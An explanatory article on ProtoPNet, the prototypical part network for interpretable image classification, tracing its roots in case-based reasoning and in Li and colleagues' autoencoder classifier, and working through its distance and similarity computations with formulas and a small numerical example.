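# ProtoPNet: how the prototypical part network works and how it is trained

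## Classifying by comparison with known cases

ProtoPNet, short for prototypical part network, is an image classifier, a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. It does this by comparing parts of the picture with stored parts of its training pictures. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the network, with bird identification as the main example. The network classifies a photograph as a clay-colored sparrow because the bird's head resembles a stored head of that species and its wing bars resemble stored wing bars. The design combines a neural network with case-based reasoning, a much older approach in artificial intelligence.

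### Cases, neighbours and prototypes

Case-based reasoning means solving a new problem by recalling a similar old one. *An Introduction to Case-Based Reasoning* (Kolodner, 1992) gives the example of a doctor who sees an unusual combination of symptoms, remembers an earlier patient with similar ones and proposes the same diagnosis, which the doctor must still check against the new patient. Sometimes the reasoner adapts an old solution, as a cook alters a recipe for a guest with an allergy. In the style Kolodner calls interpretive, which includes classification, the reasoner compares a new situation with old ones to decide what kind of thing it is.

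PROTOS, a program from the late 1980s, diagnosed hearing disorders by finding the stored case that best matched a new patient and returning that case's diagnosis. It also recorded how typical each case was of its diagnosis and which features distinguished similar cases. In one problem, the first candidate diagnosis was a disorder due to age, but the most typical stored case of that disorder matched the patient poorly. The patient had a feature recorded as distinguishing that case from one of combined age and noise damage, so PROTOS tried the second case, which matched.

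Classifying by comparison depends on what counts as similar. Kolodner notes that the ratio of the two sides' strengths helps predict the outcome of a battle, while either side's strength alone is of little use. A program that compares raw strengths will therefore recall the wrong battles. Finding the right derived features, such as this ratio, was a central problem for the field in 1992, and neural networks later took over this task.

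The simplest case-based classifier is nearest neighbours, which needs no training. It stores every training example with its label. For a new example $x$, it computes the distance to each stored example, usually the Euclidean distance $\|x - x_i\|_2$, and returns the majority label of the $k$ closest. With $k = 1$, it returns the label of the closest example. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, name two drawbacks. The search can be slow, because each prediction may need a great many distances, and the closest example may be unusual and therefore little help in understanding its class. Distances between raw pixels are also a poor measure of similarity, since moving a bird slightly to the left changes most of the pixel values. The usual remedy is to learn a mapping $\phi$ from images to vectors and use $\|\phi(x_1) - \phi(x_2)\|_2$ instead, which amounts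 to learning a new distance.

Prototype methods deal with the other two drawbacks by keeping only some of the cases. Bien and Tibshirani (2011), in *Prototype selection for interpretable classification*, set out what a good selection should do. Every training point should have a prototype of its own class within some distance $\varepsilon$, no point should have a prototype of another class that close, and there should be as few prototypes as possible. Their method minimises the sum

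$$\text{(points left uncovered)} + \text{(wrong-class coverings)} + \lambda \times \text{(number of prototypes)}.$$

They usually set $\lambda$ to one divided by the number of training points, so the third term only breaks ties. Large problems take too much computation to solve exactly. Their preferred algorithm is a greedy one that, at each step, adds the training point that improves the sum most. A new example then takes the class of its nearest prototype. If every training point is a prototype, the method is the same as one-nearest-neighbour classification.

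On 7,291 scanned digits from US ZIP codes, the most accurate selection of prototypes kept 3,372 images and misclassified 2.49% of the test digits, compared with 3.09% for one nearest neighbour using the full set. The 2.49% is slightly optimistic, as the paper acknowledges, because it is the lowest point on a curve measured on the test images. The selection kept only seven of the 1,005 images of 1s but 493 of the 1,194 images of 0s, because people write 0s in more varied ways. The first prototype, a 1, covered 986 of the 1s alone.

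Still, 3,372 images is 46% of the training set, more than anyone would look through. After the first 458 prototypes, each further one covered only itself, yet accuracy kept improving as the method added more, so a list short enough for a person to take in was less accurate.

*The Bayesian Case Model* (Kim, Rudin and Shah, 2015) added a way to identify which features of a prototype matter. The model sorts unlabelled data into clusters and describes each cluster by one real observation, its prototype, and a set of important features. In a collection of recipes, it found a cluster whose prototype was "Generic Chili Recipe" and whose important ingredients were beer, chili powder and tomato. The model treats each observation as a mixture of pieces copied from prototypes. For an important feature, the prototype's value gets prior weight $\lambda(1 + c)$ and every other value gets $\lambda$. For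 an unimportant feature, all values get the same weight. The paper's digit experiment used $\lambda = 1$ and $c = 50$, so the prototype's value for an important feature got 51 times the prior weight of any other value.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether examples help people. Twenty-four participants assigned recipes, which they saw only as lists of ingredients, to clusters. They were right 85.9% of the time when they saw the ingredients of a prototype for each cluster, and 71.3% of the time when they saw each cluster's top ingredients from a standard topic model. They took about as long either way and reported no preference, so they seem not to have noticed that they did better with examples. The experimenters did not mark important features, so the result supports showing people a real case but does not test the second half of the model.

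### From whole cases to parts of images

The recipe model can match different parts of a dish to different prototypes. Rudin and colleagues illustrate this with a strawberry cheesecake, which resembles a plain cheesecake in one part and a strawberry pancake recipe in another. Comparing whole recipes misses both similarities. In a table of ingredients, a part is a subset of the columns, while in a photograph it is a region that can appear anywhere in the frame.

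Computer vision already had a method of this kind, the bag of visual words. A fixed procedure, typically the Scale Invariant Feature Transform (SIFT), turned small areas of an image into vectors describing their local edges. A clustering step grouped such vectors from many images into a vocabulary of typical patches, the "words". Each image was then represented by how often each word occurred in it, and a separate classifier learned from these counts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the similarity to ProtoPNet and say that the difference lies in the training. People designed the SIFT features by hand, and the vocabulary was complete before classifier training began. If two sparrow species differed only in a stripe, and clustering had assigned both versions of the stripe to the same word, training the classifier could not recover the difference.

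A convolutional neural network learns its features from labelled images. It passes an image through a stack of layers, each of which slides small filters across its input and records how strongly each filter responds at each place. This produces a feature map, a grid of vectors that keeps the rough layout of the image. In ProtoPNet's bird experiments, an image of 224×224 pixels becomes a 7×7 grid with a vector of $D$ numbers at each position, where $D$ is 128, 256 or 512. Each position corresponds to a square of about 32×32 pixels, although its vector also depends on the surrounding pixels. A latent patch is a piece of the feature map with the same shape as a prototype. In the standard model, each latent patch is the vector at one grid position.

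At its far end a classifier produces one number per class, the logit. The softmax function turns logits $v_1, \dots, v_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{v_k}}{\sum_{k'} e^{v_{k'}}}.$$

With two species and logits of 2 and 0, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. The usual measure of error in training is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the true class. Here it is 0.13 if the first species is correct and 2.13 if the second is. Gradient descent then changes the network's weights in many small steps that lower the average error.

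The standard test for ProtoPNet and its relatives is CUB-200-2011, a dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Wah, Branson and colleagues describe it in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* as an extended version of an earlier collection, with about twice as many images per species. The catalogue of the software library TensorFlow lists 5,994 training and 5,794 test images, or about 30 of each per species. Every photograph comes with a box around the bird and the locations of up to 15 body parts. ProtoPNet learns from the species labels and does not use the part locations, though Chen and colleagues used the boxes to crop the images.

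Caltech, which hosts the dataset, warns that some of the dataset's photographs are also in ImageNet, the large image collection on which most vision networks are first trained. ProtoPNet's convolutional layers start from a network pretrained this way, so they may have already been trained on some of the test photographs. This matters more for absolute accuracy figures than for comparisons between models that start from the same network.

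### What "prototype" means

The word "prototype" has several meanings in this literature. For Bien and Tibshirani, and for Kim and colleagues, a prototype is a real training case. In other methods it is an average, as in k-means clustering, which describes each group by the mean of its members. On the ZIP code digits, those means looked blurred next to the sharp originals that Bien and Tibshirani's method selected. Bien and Tibshirani acknowledge that a prototype can classify better if it doesn't have to be a training case. Such a prototype is also harder to interpret, since the average of several hundred English words, for example, is not a word.

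A third use causes the most confusion, because the name is so close. Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, address a different task, in which a classifier meets new classes with only a few labelled examples of each. Their network maps each example to a vector $f(x)$, and the prototype of class $k$ is the mean over the set $S_k$ of its examples:

$$c_k = \frac{1}{|S_k|} \sum_{x_i \in S_k} f(x_i).$$

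A softmax over the negative distances to these means gives the class probabilities. Each class has one prototype, which represents whole images and need not correspond to an actual picture. In a test on CUB-200-2011, Snell and colleagues computed each species' prototype from descriptive data about the species, without using any photographs of it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2017) point out in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* that such prototypes do not need to be interpretable.

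ProtoPNet has ten prototypes per class, each representing part of an image. The prototypes begin as free vectors, which gradient descent can move anywhere. A later step replaces each one with a latent patch from a real training image.

### Explanations inside the computation

Besides producing neat pictures, the replacement step addresses an objection to explaining a network after the fact. Cynthia Rudin, who leads the Duke group and is an author of both the recipe model and ProtoPNet, has made this objection at length. The usual practice is to train a network for accuracy alone, then either fit a second, simpler model to its behaviour or draw a saliency map, a heat map of the pixels that most affect the output. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that if the simpler model matched the network everywhere, it could replace the network.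 If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user cannot tell which. Even full agreement on the outputs would not show that the simpler model explains the network, since two models can give the same answers from different inputs.

Another weakness of saliency maps is that they show which parts of an image the network uses, but not how it uses them. Rudin shows a photograph of a husky with two maps, one for the class "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. Rudin chose this single example to make the point, so it doesn't show how often the problem arises. Li and colleagues add that one can often produce several convincing explanations of the same decision that contradict each other.

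A partial account of a network's computation may still be true and useful. Rudin partly accepts this, but proposes calling such accounts summaries or trends so that nobody mistakes them for the computation itself. The alternative is a network whose explanation consists of numbers it actually used. Some earlier networks with built-in attention could show which region of an image they relied on. Chen and colleagues want the network to also show the known case that the region resembles.

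In ProtoPNet, the similarity scores and their weights determine the class, and a reader can check the sum. But the features still come from an ordinary deep network. Rudin and colleagues concede that a person may be unable to follow the mapping from image to features, and they rely on the person to verify by eye that a feature is what it appears to be. A user can be sure that a match with a certain patch raised the sparrow's score, but the design alone does not show whether the match was due to the shape of the head, its colour or the blurred leaves behind it.

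ProtoPNet uses a pretrained convolutional network, called the backbone, and two small add-on layers to turn an image into a feature map. It compares every latent patch with every prototype, 2,000 of them for the 200 bird species, and keeps each prototype's highest similarity anywhere in the image. A last linear layer turns those 2,000 similarity scores into 200 logits. Training has three stages. First, gradient descent shapes the features and the prototypes together. Projection then replaces each prototype with the nearest latent patch from training images of its class. Finally, only the last layer changes, under a penalty that pushes most of the weights connecting prototypes to classes other than their own towards zero. Much of this design comes from a classifier that Li and colleagues built a year earlier. That classifier compared whole images and visualized its prototypes with an autoencoder,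 a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it.

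## The 2018 autoencoder classifier with whole-image prototypes

Li and colleagues posted their classifier in 2017 and published it at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in 2018. The prototypes in older methods were training cases, which anyone could look at. In the new classifier, gradient descent adjusts the prototypes in a learned feature space. Each prototype is therefore a list of numbers, and Li and colleagues used an autoencoder to turn it back into a picture.

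### From image to class

The encoder $f$ compresses an image $x$ into a short vector $z = f(x)$, called its code. The decoder $g$ turns a code into an image of the original size, and training makes $g(f(x))$ resemble $x$. The prototypes $p_1, \dots, p_m$ are vectors of the same length as a code, so the decoder can also turn a prototype into an image.

To classify an image, the prototype layer computes the squared distance from its code to every prototype. A weight matrix $W$, with one row per class and one column per prototype, then combines the distances into logits:

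$$d_j = \|z - p_j\|_2^2, \qquad v_k = \sum_{j=1}^{m} W_{kj}\, d_j.$$

Softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The decoder is used only during training and to visualize the prototypes, not to classify images.

The simplest version has one prototype per class and fixes $W$ at the negative identity matrix, so $v_k = -d_k$ and the network predicts the class of the nearest prototype. Snell and colleagues' few-shot classifier follows the same rule but uses class means instead of learned vectors. Because it is hard to know in advance how many prototypes each class needs, Li and colleagues normally learn $W$ by gradient descent as well. Prototypes are then not assigned to classes beforehand, and one has to read the weights after training to see which class each prototype represents.

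### The four terms of the loss

Training minimises

$$L = E + \lambda R + \lambda_1 R_1 + \lambda_2 R_2 .$$

$E$ is the cross-entropy, and $R$ is the average squared difference between the training images and their reconstructions. The other two terms concern the prototypes:

$$R_1 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \min_{i} \|p_j - f(x_i)\|_2^2, \qquad R_2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{j} \|f(x_i) - p_j\|_2^2 .$$

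$R_1$ is small when every prototype lies near the code of some training image, and $R_2$ is small when the code of every training image lies near some prototype. Neither term uses the class labels.

Reducing one of $R_1$ and $R_2$ can increase the other. For example, if codes were single numbers and three training images had the codes 0, 1 and 10, prototypes at 0 and 1 would give $R_1 = 0$, since each coincides with an image, but $R_2 = 27$, because the image at 10 is 9 away from the nearest prototype. Moving the prototypes to 0.5 and 10 cuts $R_2$ to about 0.17 but raises $R_1$ to 0.125, since no image has the code 0.5. $R_2$ is the quantity that k-means clustering minimises, and it is lowest when each prototype is the average of the codes nearest to it. $R_1$ is zero whenever every prototype coincides with a training image, even if they all coincide with the same one.

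$R_1$ is included so that the prototypes decode to realistic images. The decoder learns to reconstruct real images from their codes and is never trained on vectors far from those codes. Because the decoder is continuous, a prototype very close to a real image's code should decode to something similar to that image.

Computing $R_1$ exactly would mean searching the whole training set for the image closest to each prototype. Because the encoder changes at every step of gradient descent, each step would require encoding all the images again (55,000 in the digit experiment). Li and colleagues search only the current step's random minibatch of 250 images. The other three terms are averages over training images, so a random batch gives a fair estimate of them. $R_1$ depends on minimum distances, and the closest image in a batch is usually farther away than the closest in the full set. The closest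 image also changes from one batch to the next, so successive steps pull a prototype towards different nearby images, and it may not converge to any one of them.

### Handwritten digits

The main experiment used MNIST, a standard set of 28×28 greyscale images of handwritten digits. Li and colleagues trained on 55,000 images, kept 5,000 for validation and tested on 10,000. The encoder's four convolutional layers shrink the grid to 14×14, 7×7, 4×4 and finally 2×2. The last layer has ten channels, so the code has 2×2×10 = 40 numbers. The decoder mirrors these layers. A sigmoid function keeps every number in the code between 0 and 1, so Li and colleagues could place 15 prototypes at random in a bounded space before training. They trained all the parts together for 1,500 epochs (passes through the training set), with $\lambda$, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ all set to 0.05. Random elastic distortions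 of the images reduced overfitting.

The network classified 99.22% of the 10,000 MNIST test images correctly. When Li and colleagues replaced the prototype layer with an ordinary layer of the same size, accuracy was 99.24%. When they also removed the decoder, leaving a plain convolutional network, it was 99.23%, one more correct image than with the prototypes. The prototypes therefore had almost no effect on accuracy in this task, but almost any reasonable convolutional network does well on MNIST, and Li and colleagues limit their conclusion to this case.

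The autoencoder also reconstructed images well, with an average squared error of 4.22 summed over 784 pixels, or typically about 0.07 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. The decoded prototypes are sharp and mostly look like real handwriting. There are three 6s, three 2s, two 3s and one of each other digit. The 6s differ in their angle and in where the loop closes.

In the published weight matrix, the prototype that looks like a 0 has a weight of −25.66 to the class "0". Its weights to the other nine digits are much smaller in magnitude and mostly positive, ranging from −1.77 for 9 to 6.16 for 3. The layer's inputs are distances, so the large negative weight lowers the logit for 0 more the farther an image's code is from the prototype. If the squared distance is 2, the prototype adds −25.66 × 2 = −51.3 to the logit for 0 and 6.16 × 2 = +12.3 to the logit for 3. At a squared distance of 0.2,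 it adds only −5.1 and +1.2.

A perfect match has distance zero and adds nothing to any logit. An image of a 0 gets the right label because it is far from the prototypes of other classes, and large negative weights turn those distances into lower logits for those classes. The network therefore classifies by elimination, which fits awkwardly with the explanation "this is a 0 because it looks like that 0". Each decision also uses all 150 weights, since every distance contributes to every logit.

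Classes with several prototypes have a further difficulty. Li and colleagues follow a test image of a 6 through the network, which gives that class a probability of 99.99%. The image's three nearest prototypes are the three 6s, and it is much closer to one of them than to the other two. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the model captures subtle differences within a class. The distances do differ, but the weights from the three prototypes to the class "6" are nearly equal, at −11.12, −10.56 and −11.20. For equal weights, simple algebra gives

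$$\sum_{j=1}^{3} \|z - p_j\|_2^2 = 3\,\|z - \bar p\|_2^2 + \text{constant},$$

where $\bar p$ is the average of the three prototypes and the constant is the same for every image. In the logit for 6, then, the three styles of 6 do almost exactly the work of one average 6. A reader who sees the best-matching 6 highlighted would reasonably believe that this match decided the matter, and it did not. The problem comes from feeding squared distances straight into a linear layer.

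One prototype is an exception to the pattern of a single large negative weight. It looks like a 2, but its weight to that class is only −2.69, while its weights to 7 and 8 are −4.82 and −4.14. A greater distance from this prototype therefore lowers the scores for all three digits. Li and colleagues point out that the drawing would look like a 7 if its tail were hidden, and like an 8 if a line joined its upper-left and lower-right ends. This explanation is sensible, and it shows how a prototype without an assigned class can reveal something about the relationships between classes. But someone who saw only the picture would call it a 2, the class to which it is most weakly connected of the three.

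### Cars and clothes

The second experiment used computer-rendered colour images of cars, at 64×64 pixels. The task was to identify the viewing angle, from −75° to 75° in steps of 15°, which makes 11 classes. There were 1,859 training images and 154 test images, and the network had 11 prototypes. It reached 93.5% accuracy on the test images, compared with 94.2% for a version without the decoder and prototype layer. The difference was again one image, 144 correct against 145. The gap was larger on the training images, at 98.2% against 99.8%. This fits Li and colleagues' impression that $R_1$ and $R_2$ reduce overfitting, which they left for others to test.

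They used the cars to show what the two terms do, by removing them and decoding the prototypes again:

| Terms in the loss | Decoded prototypes |
|---|---|
| $R_1$ and $R_2$ | recognisable cars at different angles |
| $R_2$ only | do not look like real images |
| $R_1$ only | some nearly the same as each other, and not covering the full range of images |
| neither | do not look like real images |

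The formulas suggest that $R_2$ does not keep the prototypes near real codes and that $R_1$ does not spread them out. The evidence here agrees, but it consists of pictures judged by eye.

Even with both terms, the decoded cars all have the same "average" colour. Li and colleagues conclude that the network has learned to ignore colour, which is irrelevant to the angle. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes, the digit model reached 89.95% without changes. The dataset's website listed a range of 87.6% to 92.5% for comparable convolutional networks. The prototypes kept the outlines of the clothes but lost stripes, collars and texture, so Li and colleagues also infer that outline matters more for this task.

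If a decoded prototype lacks stripes, the classifier may ignore stripes, or the decoder may just have been unable to draw them. When a code lacks some detail, the decoder's best guess under a squared-error loss is the average over everything the detail could have been. Averaging many car colours gives a muddy colour, and averaging many stripe patterns gives plain cloth.

### Why ProtoPNet has no decoder

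Chen and colleagues report that the autoencoder network does not produce realistic prototype images when trained on natural photographs. A code of 40 numbers can hold most of what distinguishes one centred digit from another. A photograph of a sparrow also contains twigs, leaves and changing light. The decoder needs these details to reconstruct the photograph, but the classifier would do better without them. *ProtoGMVAE* (Blanchard, Ducottet and colleagues, 2026) describes a related conflict. When two images look alike but belong to different classes, reconstruction would place their codes close together, while classification would move them apart.

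Later attempts to improve the decoder have had mixed results. Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues (2022), in *ProtoVAE*, used a variational autoencoder, whose encoder gives a range of possible codes for each image instead of a single code. The decoder learns to handle the whole range, so it copes better with prototypes that lie some way from the training data. The method works well on MNIST. Kim and Ha (2026), in *Engram Memory Network*, found that ProtoVAE's decoded prototypes were blurry on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs of animals and vehicles. They excluded ProtoVAE from their comparisons on CUB-200-2011 and a set of skin-lesion images because its decoded prototypes were uninformative there. So the difficulty that Chen and colleagues reported with photographs remained eight years later, even with a better decoder, on the same bird dataset.

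Chen and colleagues also say that removing the decoder improved accuracy. Later comparisons don't settle this. Using the same small encoder for both models, Gautam and colleagues measured 84.6% on CIFAR-10 for their decoder model and 67.8% for ProtoPNet. Kim and Ha trained each model by its official procedure and got the opposite order, with 81.59% for the decoder model and 94.30% for ProtoPNet. The most likely reason is that ProtoPNet's usual procedure starts from a large pretrained backbone, in which case the gap Kim and Ha found reflects the backbone more than the decoder.

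A more faithful decoder would not fix everything, because the prototype itself may be in the wrong place in the feature space. Carmichael and colleagues (2024), in *This Probably Looks Exactly Like That*, built a classifier on an invertible network, in which every point in the feature space corresponds to exactly one image, so nothing is lost in decoding. They also describe another researcher's earlier attempt to extract prototypes from such a model. Those prototypes looked like noise, and the researcher showed the nearest training images instead.

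$R_1$ pulls prototypes toward real data but sets no limit on how far away they may be, and the other three terms can outweigh it. The network can also reduce the distances without making the prototypes more realistic, by shrinking the whole feature space and enlarging the weights in $W$ to compensate. Narayanan and Bergen (2024), in *Prototype-Based Methods in Explainable AI and Emerging Opportunities in the Geosciences*, note that decoded prototypes are not guaranteed to be plausible and that some may be impossible for a person to interpret. ProtoPNet removes the distance between prototypes and real data by projecting each prototype onto the features of a training patch, so its user sees part of a training photograph instead of a decoded picture.

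Some researchers still prefer decoders to projection. Blanchard and colleagues object that projection lowers accuracy and interrupts training. They credit Li and colleagues with the natural alternative, a decoder, and their own prototypes, like those of 2017, have no assigned class. They tested their method on digits, clothing, house numbers and CIFAR-10, all of them very small images. *ProtoX-AD* (2026) uses decoded prototypes to detect anomalies in time series, where the decoder has to produce a curve rather than a photograph.

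### From whole images to parts

The remaining limit, which is unrelated to the decoder, is that the network compares whole images. The encoder's last feature map on MNIST is a 2×2 grid, but the network flattens it into a single vector before comparing it with the prototypes, so an image is close to a prototype only if all four positions agree. This suits digits that are already cropped and centred. But if a sparrow is perched in one photograph and flying in another, the two images may share little besides a striped head, and a single distance between whole images cannot record that match.

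ProtoPNet leaves the grid intact and compares prototypes with single positions in it. *Deep Prototype Learning* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of prototype methods in medical imaging, describes a general move in this direction, from global prototypes to regional ones. It calls explanations that retrieve whole examples case-based and those that point to regions part-based. It also warns that comparing inputs with prototypes does not by itself make a model easier to interpret than a linear classifier. Whether it is easier to interpret depends on how the method constrains the prototypes, ties them to data and checks them.

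ProtoPNet kept the basic layout of learned features, squared distances to learned vectors, one linear layer and softmax. It dropped the decoder, $R$ and $R_1$. It kept a narrower form of $R_2$ as the cluster cost and added a separation cost that keeps images away from the prototypes of other classes.

| | Li and colleagues | ProtoPNet |
|---|---|---|
| A prototype represents | a whole image | part of an image |
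| Features come from | an encoder trained with the rest of the network | a pretrained backbone and add-on layers |
| Input to the linear layer | squared distances | similarity scores, which are high when the distance is small |
| A prototype's class | read from the weights after training | assigned before training, ten prototypes per class |
| Each training image should be near | any prototype | a prototype of its own class |
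| Tie to real data | $R_1$ encourages closeness | projection makes the prototype equal to a training patch |
| Picture of a prototype | drawn by the decoder | cut from a training photograph |
| Class weights | learned together with everything else | fixed at first, fitted at the end |

Similarity scores make the explanation easier to read, because a good match now adds points to a class. The scores are also not a linear function of squared distance, so several prototypes of one class no longer reduce to their average. However, training is more complicated. Li and colleagues minimised one loss throughout, whereas ProtoPNet's training stops gradient descent to replace the prototypes and then fits the last layer separately.

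## From an image to prototype similarity scores

With a VGG-16 backbone and the 200 bird species, ProtoPNet turns a photograph into logits through arrays of the following shapes. Max pooling keeps only each prototype's highest similarity.

| Output of | Shape | How many numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Input image | 224×224×3 | 150,528 |
| Backbone | 7×7×512 | 25,088 |
| Add-on layers | 7×7×128 | 6,272 |
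| Comparison with the prototypes | 7×7×2,000 | 98,000 |
| Max pooling | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Last layer | 200 | 200 |

### The feature map

The input has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. The backbone is a pretrained network without its classification layers. *Interpretability by Design* (Chen, 2020), a doctoral dissertation by the first author of the ProtoPNet paper, lists six backbones: VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-34, ResNet-152, DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-161. All six halve the width and height of the grid five times, from 224 to 112, 56, 28, 14 and finally 7.

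The two add-on layers are 1×1 convolutions. A 1×1 convolution multiplies the vector at each grid position by the same matrix and does not mix neighbouring positions, so the grid stays 7×7 and only the length of the vectors changes. If $u$ is the backbone's vector at one position, the add-on layers compute

$$z = \sigma\big(W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 u + b_1) + b_2\big).$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the sigmoid $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Both layers have $D$ output channels, and $D$ is also the length of a prototype.

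Chen chose $D$ for each backbone from 128, 256 and 512 by cross-validation, training on part of the data and checking on the rest. The VGG and DenseNet backbones have 128 channels, ResNet-34 has 256 and ResNet-152 has 512. The November 2018 version of the ProtoPNet paper used 512 with VGG-16, so the later VGG-16 network uses a quarter as many numbers per position.

The sigmoid keeps every value in a latent patch between 0 and 1, so the prototypes can start with random values in the same range, as in the autoencoder classifier. Gradient descent may later move a prototype's values outside this range, but projection brings them back by replacing the prototype with a real latent patch. After that, the squared distance between a prototype and a latent patch can't exceed $D$, because each channel contributes at most 1.

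### The prototypes

In general a prototype has the shape $H_1 \times W_1 \times D$, where $H_1$ and $W_1$ are no larger than the height and width of the feature map. The network slides the prototype over the feature map and compares it with every piece of the same shape. A 2×2 prototype would fit into a 7×7 feature map in 36 places, but a 7×7 prototype would fit in only one, so the network would be comparing whole images.

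The standard model uses 1×1 prototypes, which fit in all 49 positions of the 7×7 grid. Chen chose this size because one position already covers a significant part of the bird, and the prototypes are meant to focus on specific parts. Chen used ten prototypes per species, judging that ten should capture enough variety since CUB-200-2011 marks at most 15 body parts per bird, but adds that one could also search for the best number by experiment.

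Chen and colleagues also trained a version on images of 336×336 pixels, with 12 prototypes per species. A larger image gives a finer grid, so each position covers a smaller share of the picture, which makes it easier to see which part of the bird a prototype represents.

A network with 2,000 prototypes of 128 numbers each is too big to follow by hand. A much smaller one does the same arithmetic. Suppose there are two classes, A and B, the feature map is a 2×2 grid, and $D = 2$. A test image of class A has these latent patches:

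| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.8) |
| Bottom | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.1, 0.1) |

Class A has the prototypes $p_1 = (0.8, 0.2)$ and $p_2 = (0.2, 0.6)$, and class B has $p_3 = (0.7, 0.7)$ and $p_4 = (0.9, 0.9)$.

### Squared distances by convolution

For one image, the bird network needs 2,000 × 49 = 98,000 squared distances. Computing them one at a time would be slow, while graphics processors have very fast routines for convolution. Expanding the square makes it possible to use those routines:

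$$\|z - p\|_2^2 = \|z\|_2^2 - 2\, z \cdot p + \|p\|_2^2 .$$

The middle term contains the inner product $z \cdot p$, the sum of the products of matching entries. An ordinary convolution with the prototypes as filters computes this at every position. For the first term, the network squares every number in the feature map and convolves the result with a filter of ones, which adds up the squares at each position. The third term is a single number per prototype and does not depend on the image.

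For the top-left patch and $p_1$, the three terms are 0.82, −2 × 0.74 and 0.68, which add up to 0.02. Subtracting the vectors and summing the squared differences gives the same answer, $0.1^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.02$.

A question on the PyTorch forum, *Similarity or distance?*, includes the released code for this step, with array sizes for a batch of 80 images. The poster asked how the code could be right when a convolution with the prototypes seems to measure similarity rather than distance. The inner product does tend to grow as two vectors become more alike, but the code multiplies it by −2 and adds the other two terms to get the squared distance. It then applies ReLU, which has no effect on a true squared distance but removes the tiny negative values that rounding can produce when a patch and a prototype nearly coincide. The code also computes 2,000 identical copies of the first term, one per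 prototype, which is wasteful but harmless.

The two extra terms also affect the result. The inner products of $p_4$ with the four patches are 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.18, so an ordinary filter would score the first three patches equally. Their squared distances to $p_4$ are 0.64, 0.50 and 0.32, so the third patch, (0.5, 0.5), is the closest. An inner product can also be larger simply because a patch's values are larger. For example, a patch of (1, 1) would have a larger inner product with $p_1$ than $p_1$ has with itself.

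The full set of squared distances is:

| Latent patch | $p_1$ (A) | $p_2$ (A) | $p_3$ (B) | $p_4$ (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left (0.9, 0.1) | 0.02 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Top right (0.2, 0.8) | 0.72 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| Bottom left (0.5, 0.5) | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Bottom right (0.1, 0.1) | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.72 | 1.28 |

Layers that compute distances instead of inner products already existed, and Chen and colleagues took the convolution method from earlier work. They added the requirement that each filter equal the features of a real training patch. Moffett, Willard and colleagues later found in *Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)* that replacing squared distance with a similarity based on angles makes ProtoPNet much less sensitive to its training settings.

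### From distance to similarity

ProtoPNet converts each squared distance into a similarity with

$$s(d^2) = \log\frac{d^2 + 1}{d^2 + \varepsilon},$$

where $d^2$ is the squared distance, the logarithm is the natural one and $\varepsilon$ is a small positive constant. With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ the formula gives:

| Squared distance | Similarity |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.210 |
| 0.001 | 6.813 |
| 0.01 | 4.605 |
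| 0.1 | 2.397 |
| 1 | 0.693 |
| 10 | 0.095 |
| 128 | 0.008 |

The similarity reaches its maximum, $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, at $d = 0$. Without $\varepsilon$, a perfect match would have infinite similarity. Perfect matches do occur, because after projection the photograph that supplied a prototype contains a patch identical to it. At moderate distances $\varepsilon$ has little effect. For example, setting it to zero would raise the similarity at $d = 0.02$ only from 3.927 to 3.932.

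At large distances the fraction approaches 1, so the similarity approaches zero, roughly as $1/d^2$. The simpler formula $-\log(d^2 + \varepsilon)$ would turn negative beyond a distance of about 1 and keep falling, so a very poor match could change a logit as much as a very good one. In the autoencoder classifier, poor matches decided the class, whereas in ProtoPNet a prototype that resembles nothing in the image adds almost nothing to the logits. When $D$ is 128, two points drawn at random from the box have an average squared distance of 21.3, which gives a similarity of about 0.05.

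Between these extremes, while $d^2$ is well above $\varepsilon$ and well below 1, the similarity is close to $-\log d^2$. Halving the squared distance then adds about 0.69, whatever the distance was to begin with. An improvement of fixed size is therefore worth far more near zero. Moving from 0.02 to 0.01 adds 0.678 to the similarity, while moving from 0.32 to 0.31 adds 0.024. The slope with respect to the squared distance is

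$$\frac{ds}{d(d^2)} = -\frac{1 - \varepsilon}{(d^2 + 1)(d^2 + \varepsilon)},$$

which is about −0.5 at a squared distance of 1, −49 at 0.02 and −9,999 at zero.

This steepness favours one close match over two moderate ones. The bottom-left patch, (0.5, 0.5), lies between the two class A prototypes, at squared distances of 0.18 and 0.10. The top-left patch is very close to $p_1$, at 0.02, and far from $p_2$, at 0.74. If the network added squared distances, as the autoencoder classifier did, the bottom-left patch would be the closer match, with a total of 0.28 against 0.76. Adding similarities instead ranks the top-left patch higher, with a total of 4.782 against 4.277.

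It is useful to turn published scores back into distances. Solving the formula for the squared distance gives

$$d^2 = \frac{1 - \varepsilon e^{s}}{e^{s} - 1}.$$

In Chen's main example, an image of a clay-colored sparrow scores 3.954 on a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 on a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head. The corresponding squared distances are about 0.019 and 0.31. Chen takes the scores to show that the clay-colored head is more strongly present in the image. The order is right, but the size of the gap depends on the measure, since the scores differ by a factor of 2.7 and the squared distances by a factor of 16.

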